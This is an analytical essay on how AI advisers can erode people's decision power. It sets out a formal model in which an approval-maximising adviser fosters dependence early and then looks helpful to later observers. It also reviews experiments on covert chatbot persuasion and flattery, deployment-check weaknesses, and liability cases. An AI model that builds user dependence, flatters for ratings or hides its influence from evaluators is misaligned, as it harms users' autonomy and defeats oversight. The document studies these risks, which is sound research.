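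By this measure, people lose decision power even when the adviser is kind. If the advice always repeats what they would have done, their decisions stay the same, but they become more exposed to a later change in the advice. An update to a chatbot could change the advice for millions of people at once. Oberman borrows the idea from republican political philosophy, which counts people as unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does.

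### When building dependence pays

The adviser in the model maximises approval, such as users' ratings. A plain answer gets the most approval for its content. A message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so it gets *c* less. Reliance itself adds αε to approval in every round, on the assumption that people who already defer to the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher. Building dependence therefore lowers approval now but raises it later.

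The value of the return depends on γ (gamma), the weight on approval one round later relative to approval now. At a γ of 0.95, approval 20 rounds away counts about 36% as much as approval now. A higher γ represents a more patient adviser or a longer relationship.

Suppose that nothing fades, so δ is zero. A single dependence-building message raises reliance by η(1 − ε), and this adds αη(1 − ε) to approval in every later round. The discounted total is

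αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ),

and the message pays if this exceeds *c*. Starting from no reliance, that requires γ to be greater than *c*/(αη + *c*).

In Oberman's example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1 and η is 0.01, so the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with a γ of 0.90 would give only plain answers. At 0.95, the first dependence-building message loses the adviser 0.1 and gains it 0.01 × 19 = 0.19, so sending it is worthwhile. The gain, 0.19(1 − ε), shrinks as reliance grows and falls to 0.1 when ε is about 0.47, which takes 64 rounds to reach from zero. The best policy is to build dependence for those 64 rounds and give plain answers from then on.

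An observer who began watching the adviser after round 64 would see only maximally helpful answers. By then, the person being advised would be following the advice nearly half the time, and would continue to do so because nothing fades.

Short sessions can remove the incentive to build dependence if reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. In a 15-round session, a dependence-building message in the first round has 14 later rounds in which to produce a benefit, and its discounted return is 0.097, slightly too low to make it worth sending. In a 16-round session the return is 0.102, which is just enough. Although the incentive appears suddenly at 16 rounds, the harm starts small, because only the first message is worth sending and reliance rises to just 1%.

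The fifteen-round result depends heavily on the chosen numbers, so it can't be taken as a safe length for a real conversation. If each message built reliance ten times as fast, with η at 0.1, the adviser would gain from building dependence in sessions of only three rounds. If 5% of reliance faded each round, the patience threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the adviser in the original example would never build dependence. Anyone using the model to set a limit would first have to measure how quickly people's reliance grows and fades.

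### A one-time check, a cap and a reset

Oberman compares three safeguards for an adviser that can only talk.

| Safeguard | What it bounds | What it leaves open | Cost in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time check at deployment | Reliance at the start, and the effect of any one message at the current level of reliance | Growth in reliance afterwards | Almost none |
| Permanent cap on reliance | The guarantee a person can lose | The incentive to build reliance up to the cap, and harm already done | Limits good advice as well as bad |
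| Regular reset | The time in which dependence can pay off | Fast growth within a session, trust the person brings back, and harm already done | Loses memory and continuity |

The one-time check certifies that people start with little or no reliance and that no single message can move them by more than their current reliance allows. Every message passes automatically, because a message affects behaviour only to the extent that the person follows advice, so its influence cannot exceed ε whatever its content. In the example, an adviser certified at zero still reaches 0.47, and raising γ to 0.99 would take it to about 0.90. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the starting level, and not on how long the relationship lasts, can rule out a nearly total loss. A test before release has the same weakness if evaluators measure persuasion only in single conversations with new users.

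A cap works differently because the conversation cannot change it. A hospital might approximate a cap by having doctors decide a fixed share of cases without seeing the model's advice. In Oberman's simple example, a 20% cap guarantees the person 80% of what they could achieve alone. The adviser would still gain by building reliance until it reached the cap, after about 22 rounds.

His guarantee for more complicated settings is much weaker, because one bad step can affect everything that follows. With a cap of ε̄, the total loss is at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². The largest possible total gain is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95. A 5% cap then allows a loss of 0.05 × 400, also 20, so a cap of 5% or more guarantees nothing. Only a very strict cap would give a useful general guarantee, but it would also block most good advice.

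Neither a cap nor a reset can undo what has already happened. If a person has a 5% chance in each round of following advice into an irreversible mistake, the chance that they have made it after 50 rounds is about 92%, although their reliance never exceeded 5%. For decisions such as resigning or signing a contract, a safeguard has to apply to the decision itself, for example a waiting period or a second opinion.

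In the model, a reset returns the person's reliance to a low level. Deleting a chatbot's stored memory would not do that, because the habit of deferring is the user's. Deletion might still help by making the chatbot less convenient to depend on, but it would also make a chatbot tutor worse, because it would no longer have a record of the student's earlier mistakes.

A closely related measure could leave the memory alone and limit the adviser's reward to the current session. Dependence that lasted into later sessions would then earn the adviser nothing, and the calculation for 15 rounds would apply even though the person's habit persisted. This is similar to the one-answer-at-a-time reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke required for their low-bandwidth oracle. However, a developer can unintentionally undermine this measure by choosing between versions of a model based on how many customers keep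 using it. That selection favours dependence that lasts for months, even when training rewards each session separately.

### What the model leaves out

In Oberman's model, a person either obeys a message or ignores it. Real people also use advice to make their own plans. A driver unexpectedly told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a different route entirely. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages this way can guarantee at least as much as the person in his model, so his limits on the loss still hold but may overstate it. He has not proved that such a person's power falls steadily as reliance grows.

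In the model, the quality of the advice does not affect reliance either. People who notice a chatbot making a serious mistake may trust it less, which would slow or reverse the growth of their dependence. A single number for reliance also cannot represent someone who follows a chatbot's advice on spelling without question but never on money.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that people can always do as well alone as they could at the start, but skills fade with disuse, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore them. Oberman also leaves out changes in what people want, although an adviser that changed a person's goals might never need to overrule that person.

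The incentive depends on Oberman's assumptions that reliance raises approval and that an adviser maximises approval over many rounds. If training rewards each reply separately, γ is zero and the adviser in his example would only answer. But the example also assumes that dependence-building messages are less popular at first. If people like flattery immediately, *c* is negative and the adviser has an incentive to flatter at any value of γ, so shortening the sessions would not remove the incentive.

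Usage records give some reason to take that possibility seriously. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. This is a correlation in feedback that users chose to submit, so it does not show that reliance caused the approval. But it suggests that ratings alone are a poor safeguard against dependence.

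### Advice that adds to a person's power

People can follow advice without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This person has lost a skill and depends on a device, but can still see where they are and go where they want. Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering when it leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

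Oberman's measure of guaranteed power can't capture such gains because it assumes the worst possible advice, and the worst adviser can always keep a person from achieving more than they would have alone. Oberman counts real help separately, as a gain that can outweigh the loss. For example, a tenant who learns from a chatbot that an eviction notice is invalid can stay in the flat, which may matter far more than a slightly greater tendency to trust the chatbot next time.

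How much someone gains from advice can depend on who else receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two rivals each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if both find it. With no advice, each can expect half the treasure. A player who alone learns the location can expect three-quarters, but if both learn it, each can again expect half. Similarly, a landlord can ask the same chatbot as a tenant how to write a valid notice. In such disputes, public advice may leave the balance of power unchanged while both sides come to rely on the adviser.

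## Experiments and usage records on people who follow model advice

Nobody can observe reliance directly, so experimenters can ask people whether they followed a piece of advice, or vary the advice at random and check whether people's answers change with it. Researchers with access to chat logs can count how often people ask a model to make a decision for them, but usually can't see what they did next. Oberman's model assumes that reliance builds up over repeated use, but most of the experiments lasted a single session.

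### Personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run at AISI with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants returned to answer questions about what they had done since.

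Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies. The control group's chatbot also made suggestions, so some of them may really have tried a new recipe or running route. But since so many people reported following hobby tips, the 75.6% figure is a poor measure of how much the model influenced anyone's life. Nobody checked what participants had done, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. No group received advice from a person, so the trial can't show whether people defer to a chatbot more readily than to a friend.

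The researchers also used language models to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and the rate stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high or very high. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people do not adjust their reliance to the risk. However, the researchers did not assign the stakes at random, and high-stakes advice can be good advice, such as telling someone with chest pain to see a doctor.

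In a randomised comparison, 77.7% of participants reported following GPT-4o's advice when it had their personal details and survey answers, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The difference is small, but a commercial chatbot with months of stored conversations has far more information about its user than GPT-4o had here.

Discussing a problem and getting advice did not make people feel better than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements, but so did people who followed tips about hobbies. People already motivated to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

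A filter also checked every reply in the trial and replaced any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The trial therefore tested whether people follow mostly sound advice. Researchers have to supply bad advice deliberately to learn how people respond to it.

### Wrong answers to reasoning problems

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

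In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven problems in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random and always with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

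Participants working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a specific job, such as arithmetic, and stays in charge of the reasoning. The experiment does not fully separate surrender from a failed check, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and was convinced would give the same answer as someone who copied it.

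The 79.8% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong answers the chatbot gave were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. This 14-point drop is an average over all problems, including those where people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference on those, accuracy still fell by about 27 points on the problems where people consulted it.

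The same figures show that an unreliable adviser can be worth having. If the chatbot is right on a fraction *q* of problems, and people use it as they did here, their expected accuracy is

71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) percent.

This exceeds 45.8% whenever *q* is greater than about 36%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised people's average score slightly, to about 51%. It helped because people find these problems hard. A pharmacist who gets 98% of doses right alone would gain from following advice this readily only if the adviser were far more accurate.

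In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and feedback together, so how much each contributed is unknown. People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a job have a strong incentive to decide well, but they may wait years to learn whether they did.

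Aghion and Tirole's theory implies that urgency should give an adviser more control. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit did not have this effect. People with the limit opened the chat on 49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9% for those without it, and they were no more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. But this is a weak test of the theory, because typing a question to a chatbot uses up much of the 30 seconds.

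In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and those who did well on a short intelligence test followed fewer. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, used the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also links low need for cognition to being persuaded. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

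### Moral advice with and without reasons

Moral questions have no answer key, so people can't learn from feedback that an adviser is unreliable. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people want reasons before they change their minds about right and wrong. In their online experiment in May 2023, they asked participants whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

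Before answering, each participant read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some saw the advice with an argument and others saw only the recommendation. All the advice came from ChatGPT, which had given opposite recommendations when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the share of the 1,269 participants in the analysis who judged it right to push the stranger.

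| Stated source | Argument included | After advice in favour | After advice against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a large effect in every row, and neither the argument nor the stated source made a statistically detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas burdensome and that advice gives them an easy way out. If so, requiring chatbots to explain their recommendations would do little to stop people from deferring to them.

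The experiment shows how easily advice can change a person's judgement about an imaginary stranger, which is quite different from a decision with consequences for the person making it. The researchers also analysed only participants who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was, and those who ignored the advice may have been more likely to fail that check. By the time the researchers wrote up the results, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. A developer can train a model to avoid taking sides on a famous dilemma, but the model may not treat a user's question about whether to report a colleague as a moral dilemma.

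### Open and covert persuasion

Advice can also serve someone other than the person who receives it. In 2026, two research teams tested how well models persuade people, and their results seem contradictory at first.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues assigned people to discuss British policy issues by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. The AI systems still moved people's agreement by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional fundraiser.

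The AI systems' advantage over debaters seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12, and the advantage disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. Since readers can't be relied on to filter out persuasive falsehoods, much of the protection against them has to come from the developer.

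Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

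Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and corresponds to about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

The covert effort failed partly because the subject rarely came up, and partly because a brief remark in a conversation about something else was much less persuasive than a discussion of the topic. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to the home page. Still, the secret instruction raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of these additional people had moved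 as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly five times what the researchers found.

The two sets of results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test covert influence. Their participants discussed an assigned issue for a median of 14 minutes, which few people do voluntarily. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

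Users in the covert group were more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other users. A company that tried this would risk losing customers. It could also try harder than the researchers did, by training the model to persuade instead of giving it a restrained instruction, or by using biased sources.

The scarcity of opportunities to influence users protects them less when they seek personal advice. A company that wanted to promote a particular view of basic income would have to wait for the subject to come up or force it into the conversation, but someone who asks a chatbot which pension to choose has already requested a recommendation.

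### Evidence that advice helps

The clearest evidence that model advice improves decisions comes from Shaw and Nave's study, in which correct chatbot answers raised accuracy by 25 points. The benefit persisted under time pressure. People working alone solved 33% of problems, while those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the problems on which it was correct. This second comparison is weaker than the randomised one because people chose how often to use the chatbot, but the gap is very wide.

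Researchers have better evidence about the quality of advice on personal problems than about its results. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. The raters had experience giving advice, for example as teachers, counsellors or fitness coaches, and were not told which replies came from models. They ranked both models above the reply that Reddit users had voted best, and the gap widened when they judged long-term benefit.

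GPT-4o outperformed the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, although GPT-5 did better on standard benchmarks. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without improving its advice. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise the human replies. The edited versions did best overall, so advice may be able to combine human experience with a model's clear writing.

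The comparison with Reddit is relevant to people who would otherwise ask strangers, but less so to people who could ask a doctor or an old friend. The raters also judged only the text of the advice and did not track anyone who acted on it. Luettgau and colleagues did track people, and found no lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Advice can seem good to an experienced coach without changing the recipient's life much. It can also have benefits that a well-being questionnaire would miss, such as a better-paid job or an earlier diagnosis.

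People who get help with a task may learn less about how to do it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained. The paper contrasts this with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which made people faster without the same loss, and suggests that students still did the reasoning themselves when they used those tools.

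### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone with less control over their own life.

| Category | What it means | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
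| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | The model confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the model | The user trusts only the model's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user lets the model make many decisions in several areas of life |

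Signs of severe reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe types were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The risk was highest for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. The average over all of Claude's traffic therefore understates the risk for people who ask about personal matters such as a divorce.

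These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or does next. In a smaller number of conversations, users gave signs that the harm had happened. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs the model had confirmed. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs of acting on a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a regretted action in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice will not return to tell the chatbot.

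Users showed the same blind spot in their ratings, which were above average for conversations with potential for distortion. The ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had gone on to regret an action. A developer who relied on ratings would learn only of problems that users had noticed.

Anthropic trains Claude with preference models, which score possible replies, as well as with raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues took 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones a preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change the rate of disempowering ones. This training signal does not appear to reward dependence strongly, but it does little to discourage it.

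Another Claude model classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The model could easily rate a conversation as severe when a person considers it moderate. The rates are more useful for comparing subjects than for measuring harm exactly. They also cover only one company's chatbot, and other chatbots attract different users and behave differently.

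### Asking for an answer or for help in thinking

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) classifies what people ask for, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked for danger in whole conversations. The paper uses "oracle" to mean an authority that people consult on subjective personal questions, not the oracle AI of the safety literature. Its typology pairs each way of using a model as an oracle with one that leaves more of the thinking to the user.

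| Task | Using the model as an oracle | Leaving the judgement to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: asks for several ways to read the text |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: asks whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: asks what might make such criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: asks for a plan for the evening | Strategist: asks for some options for the evening |
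| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: asks for a love letter | Editor: asks for changes to a draft |

They applied this typology to about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. Subjective personal questions made up only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts. People used the model as an oracle more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, compared with about half the time when they were choosing what to do or how to express themselves.

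The 90% figure partly reflects how people talk. A blunt question is evidence that someone wants a verdict, but not that they will accept it. For example, people almost always ask a friend whether a manager was unfair rather than ask for a list of relevant considerations, and they may well disagree with the answer.

In WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share of oracle prompts did not change significantly, although people increasingly asked the model to interpret situations and less often asked it to set out options. The users also changed over that period, so the data can't show how any one person's prompts changed.

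Cheng and colleagues built a tool that let people donate their chat histories. Fifty-two Americans contributed about 140,000 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among each person's subjective questions, the odds of using the model as an oracle, by asking it for a verdict, rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict in half of such questions would do so in about 58% a year later. Oracle use stayed flat as a share of all prompts, including those about facts or code, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing.

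Before seeing the analysis, participants said which of these roles they had given AI and ranked them by frequency. They under-reported how much they used it as an oracle. Many were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw the results, and said they intended to use AI this way less. The tool's unflattering label for oracle use, "Tell me what to think or do", may partly explain their dissatisfaction, since the alternative was labeled "Help me work it out myself". But the gap between their reports and their records is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much they depend on a chatbot.

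### Whether reliance grows with use

The experiments used random assignment, so they can show that the advice caused a change, but mostly over short periods and on questions the researchers chose. The usage records cover real problems and, in the donated histories, several years of use, but they have no comparison group and do not show what happened afterwards.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Period | What they could not observe |
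|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Whether people said they followed advice | Two to three weeks | Whether they really did |
| Shaw and Nave | Whether people gave the chatbot's answer | One session | Behaviour outside test problems |
| Velez and colleagues | Changes in opinion on one policy | Eight weeks | The effect of a more determined effort |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of risk in conversations | One week, and a year of user feedback | What most users did next |
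| Cheng and colleagues | What people asked for | Up to almost four years | Whether they followed the answer |

The donated histories are the best evidence that reliance grows. The participants' total number of messages roughly doubled each year, and their oracle prompts slightly more than doubled, so the oracle share of all prompts stayed flat. But reliance is a share of a person's behaviour, not of their prompts. The number of decisions in a person's life does not double every year, so a growing fraction of those decisions was presumably reaching the chatbot. The evidence is still thin, because the 52 donors were regular users who already asked AI about personal matters, and people who tried this and gave up are missing.

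Other findings are consistent with this but inconclusive. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more experienced chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice, but people who like following advice may also use chatbots more. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues rated their trust in the service at 3.27 out of 5 at first and 3.42 after about a month. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of at least moderate disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, even within the riskiest subjects. They could not tell whether users had changed, different users had begun giving feedback, or people had become more comfortable discussing their troubles.

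Some results count against steady growth in models' influence, at least over opinions. The covert arguments about basic income had no detectable effect in any of seven weekly surveys and showed no clear sign of a cumulative effect. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their opinions moved no further. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A habit of asking a chatbot what to do may last longer than a changed opinion about a policy, because each use renews the habit.

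What a model says may affect how fast people form the habit of relying on it. Cheng and colleagues analysed about 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a longer study of sycophantic AI, and found that those who had talked to sycophantic or biased models used them more as oracles. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them. Both results fit the assumption in Oberman's model that flattering messages build reliance and plain answers do not, but neither provides a rate to use in it.

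To estimate that rate, researchers could run Shaw and Nave's experiment repeatedly on the same people over many months. They would assign some to use a chatbot daily, give everyone occasional wrong answers, and see whether the regular users came to accept more of them. They would also test everyone without the chatbot, to separate growing trust from fading skill. No ethics board is likely to let them plant bad advice about a marriage or a medical treatment, so the test would have to use puzzles and other harmless tasks instead of the personal decisions for which Sharma and colleagues found the highest risk.

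## Who is responsible when a person follows a model's advice

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to recommend drug doses. A patient has a serious infection, and the model recommends the standard dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. The patient's kidneys began to fail overnight, but the hospital's software gave the model the previous day's blood tests. The doctor has dozens of recommendations to approve that shift and accepts this one within seconds. The drug builds up in the patient's blood and causes permanent hearing loss.

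| | Could they foresee the error? | Could they prevent it? | Did they have the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Knew that models make mistakes, but had no reason to suspect this one | Yes, by opening the latest test results, given enough time | Yes, for this patient |
| Hospital | Yes, if it had tested the software on patients whose condition changed quickly | Yes, by supplying current results or giving doctors fewer cases | No, but it chose the software and the workload |
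| Developer | Knew the type of error, but nothing about this patient | Partly, by training the model to ask how old the results were | No |

The doctor had the right to decide, but the hospital determined how much time and information the doctor had. A simple test would have revealed the delay in the blood results, so most of the blame seems to belong to the hospital. Blame is harder to assign if the results were current and the model ignored them, which it had never done in testing. In that case, the hospital and the developer could have foreseen that the model would sometimes be wrong, but not when or how.

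### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, expected cases like the harder one to become common. He started from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know roughly how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions, and so does an operator who has read the manual. But a machine that learns can develop behaviour neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is fairly to blame for some of the harm they do.

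He was thinking of machines that change their own rules as they operate, whereas most chatbots have fixed weights. The argument still applies to chatbots, because a developer cannot predict what even a fixed model will tell every new patient. Its weak point is the assumption that blame requires foreseeing the specific mistake. A dog's owner can know that the dog bites without knowing which visitor it will bite. Similarly, a developer or hospital that knows a model makes unpredictable mistakes can be to blame for using it without precautions. The gap then covers only harm that happens after everyone has taken reasonable care. Such harm may be nobody's fault, but the patient still needs compensation.

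People can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its maker. One case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them unprepared.

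Elish's evidence is a small number of historical accidents, so it shows how blame can be misplaced, but not how often this happens. The hospital case is similar to those accidents because the doctor's name is on the prescription, so an investigator will find the doctor's mistake first.

American malpractice law may add to the pressure on doctors. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the law generally protects doctors who follow the accepted standard of care. A doctor risks liability for accepting a model's unusual recommendation if it turns out to be wrong, but usually not for rejecting one that was right. Doctors are therefore safest from liability when they use the model only to confirm standard treatment, which gives up much of its possible benefit.

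A common reply to Matthias is that institutions can decide in advance who will answer for a system. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed that a sufficiently senior person agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A hospital could similarly promise to compensate any patient injured by the model's advice, and buy insurance to cover the compensation. Hospitals already pay for many employee mistakes that no manager could have foreseen.

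This solves the problem of compensation, and it gives the hospital a financial reason to find faults. It is less clear whether it solves the problem of blame, because agreeing to be blamed for something doesn't give a person control over it. An institution could also assign the responsibility to whoever has the least power to refuse it. A contract that made the doctor answerable for every approval would formally close the gap but create the situation Elish describes.

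### Decisions about chatbots and lawyers

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

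Air Canada had denied liability for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple. Air Canada wrote the policy, ran the chatbot and could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against the policy. A developer whose general-purpose chatbot gives a wrong answer about another company's fares is in a different position.

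Courts have been much less sympathetic to lawyers who rely on chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other signed the filing without checking it. The judge punished them for acting in bad faith, since they stood by the cases after others questioned whether they existed. He accepted that using AI for research is not improper in itself.

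Two years later, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring the practice. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations and removed them from the case, but did not sanction their firm, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent this.

A lawyer with access to a legal database can check within minutes whether a decision exists, and has the authority to delete it from a draft, so these lawyers were not moral crumple zones. The doctor in the hospital case has the same formal duty to check, but checking a dose against a patient's whole record takes longer, and the doctor does not control the workload. Holding the person who signs responsible is therefore fair to the lawyers but much less fair to the doctor.

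### Suits over advice to vulnerable users

In the lawsuits families have brought against chatbot companies, the user was often a teenager or someone in a mental health crisis. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her claims included negligence and defective design. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was responsible.

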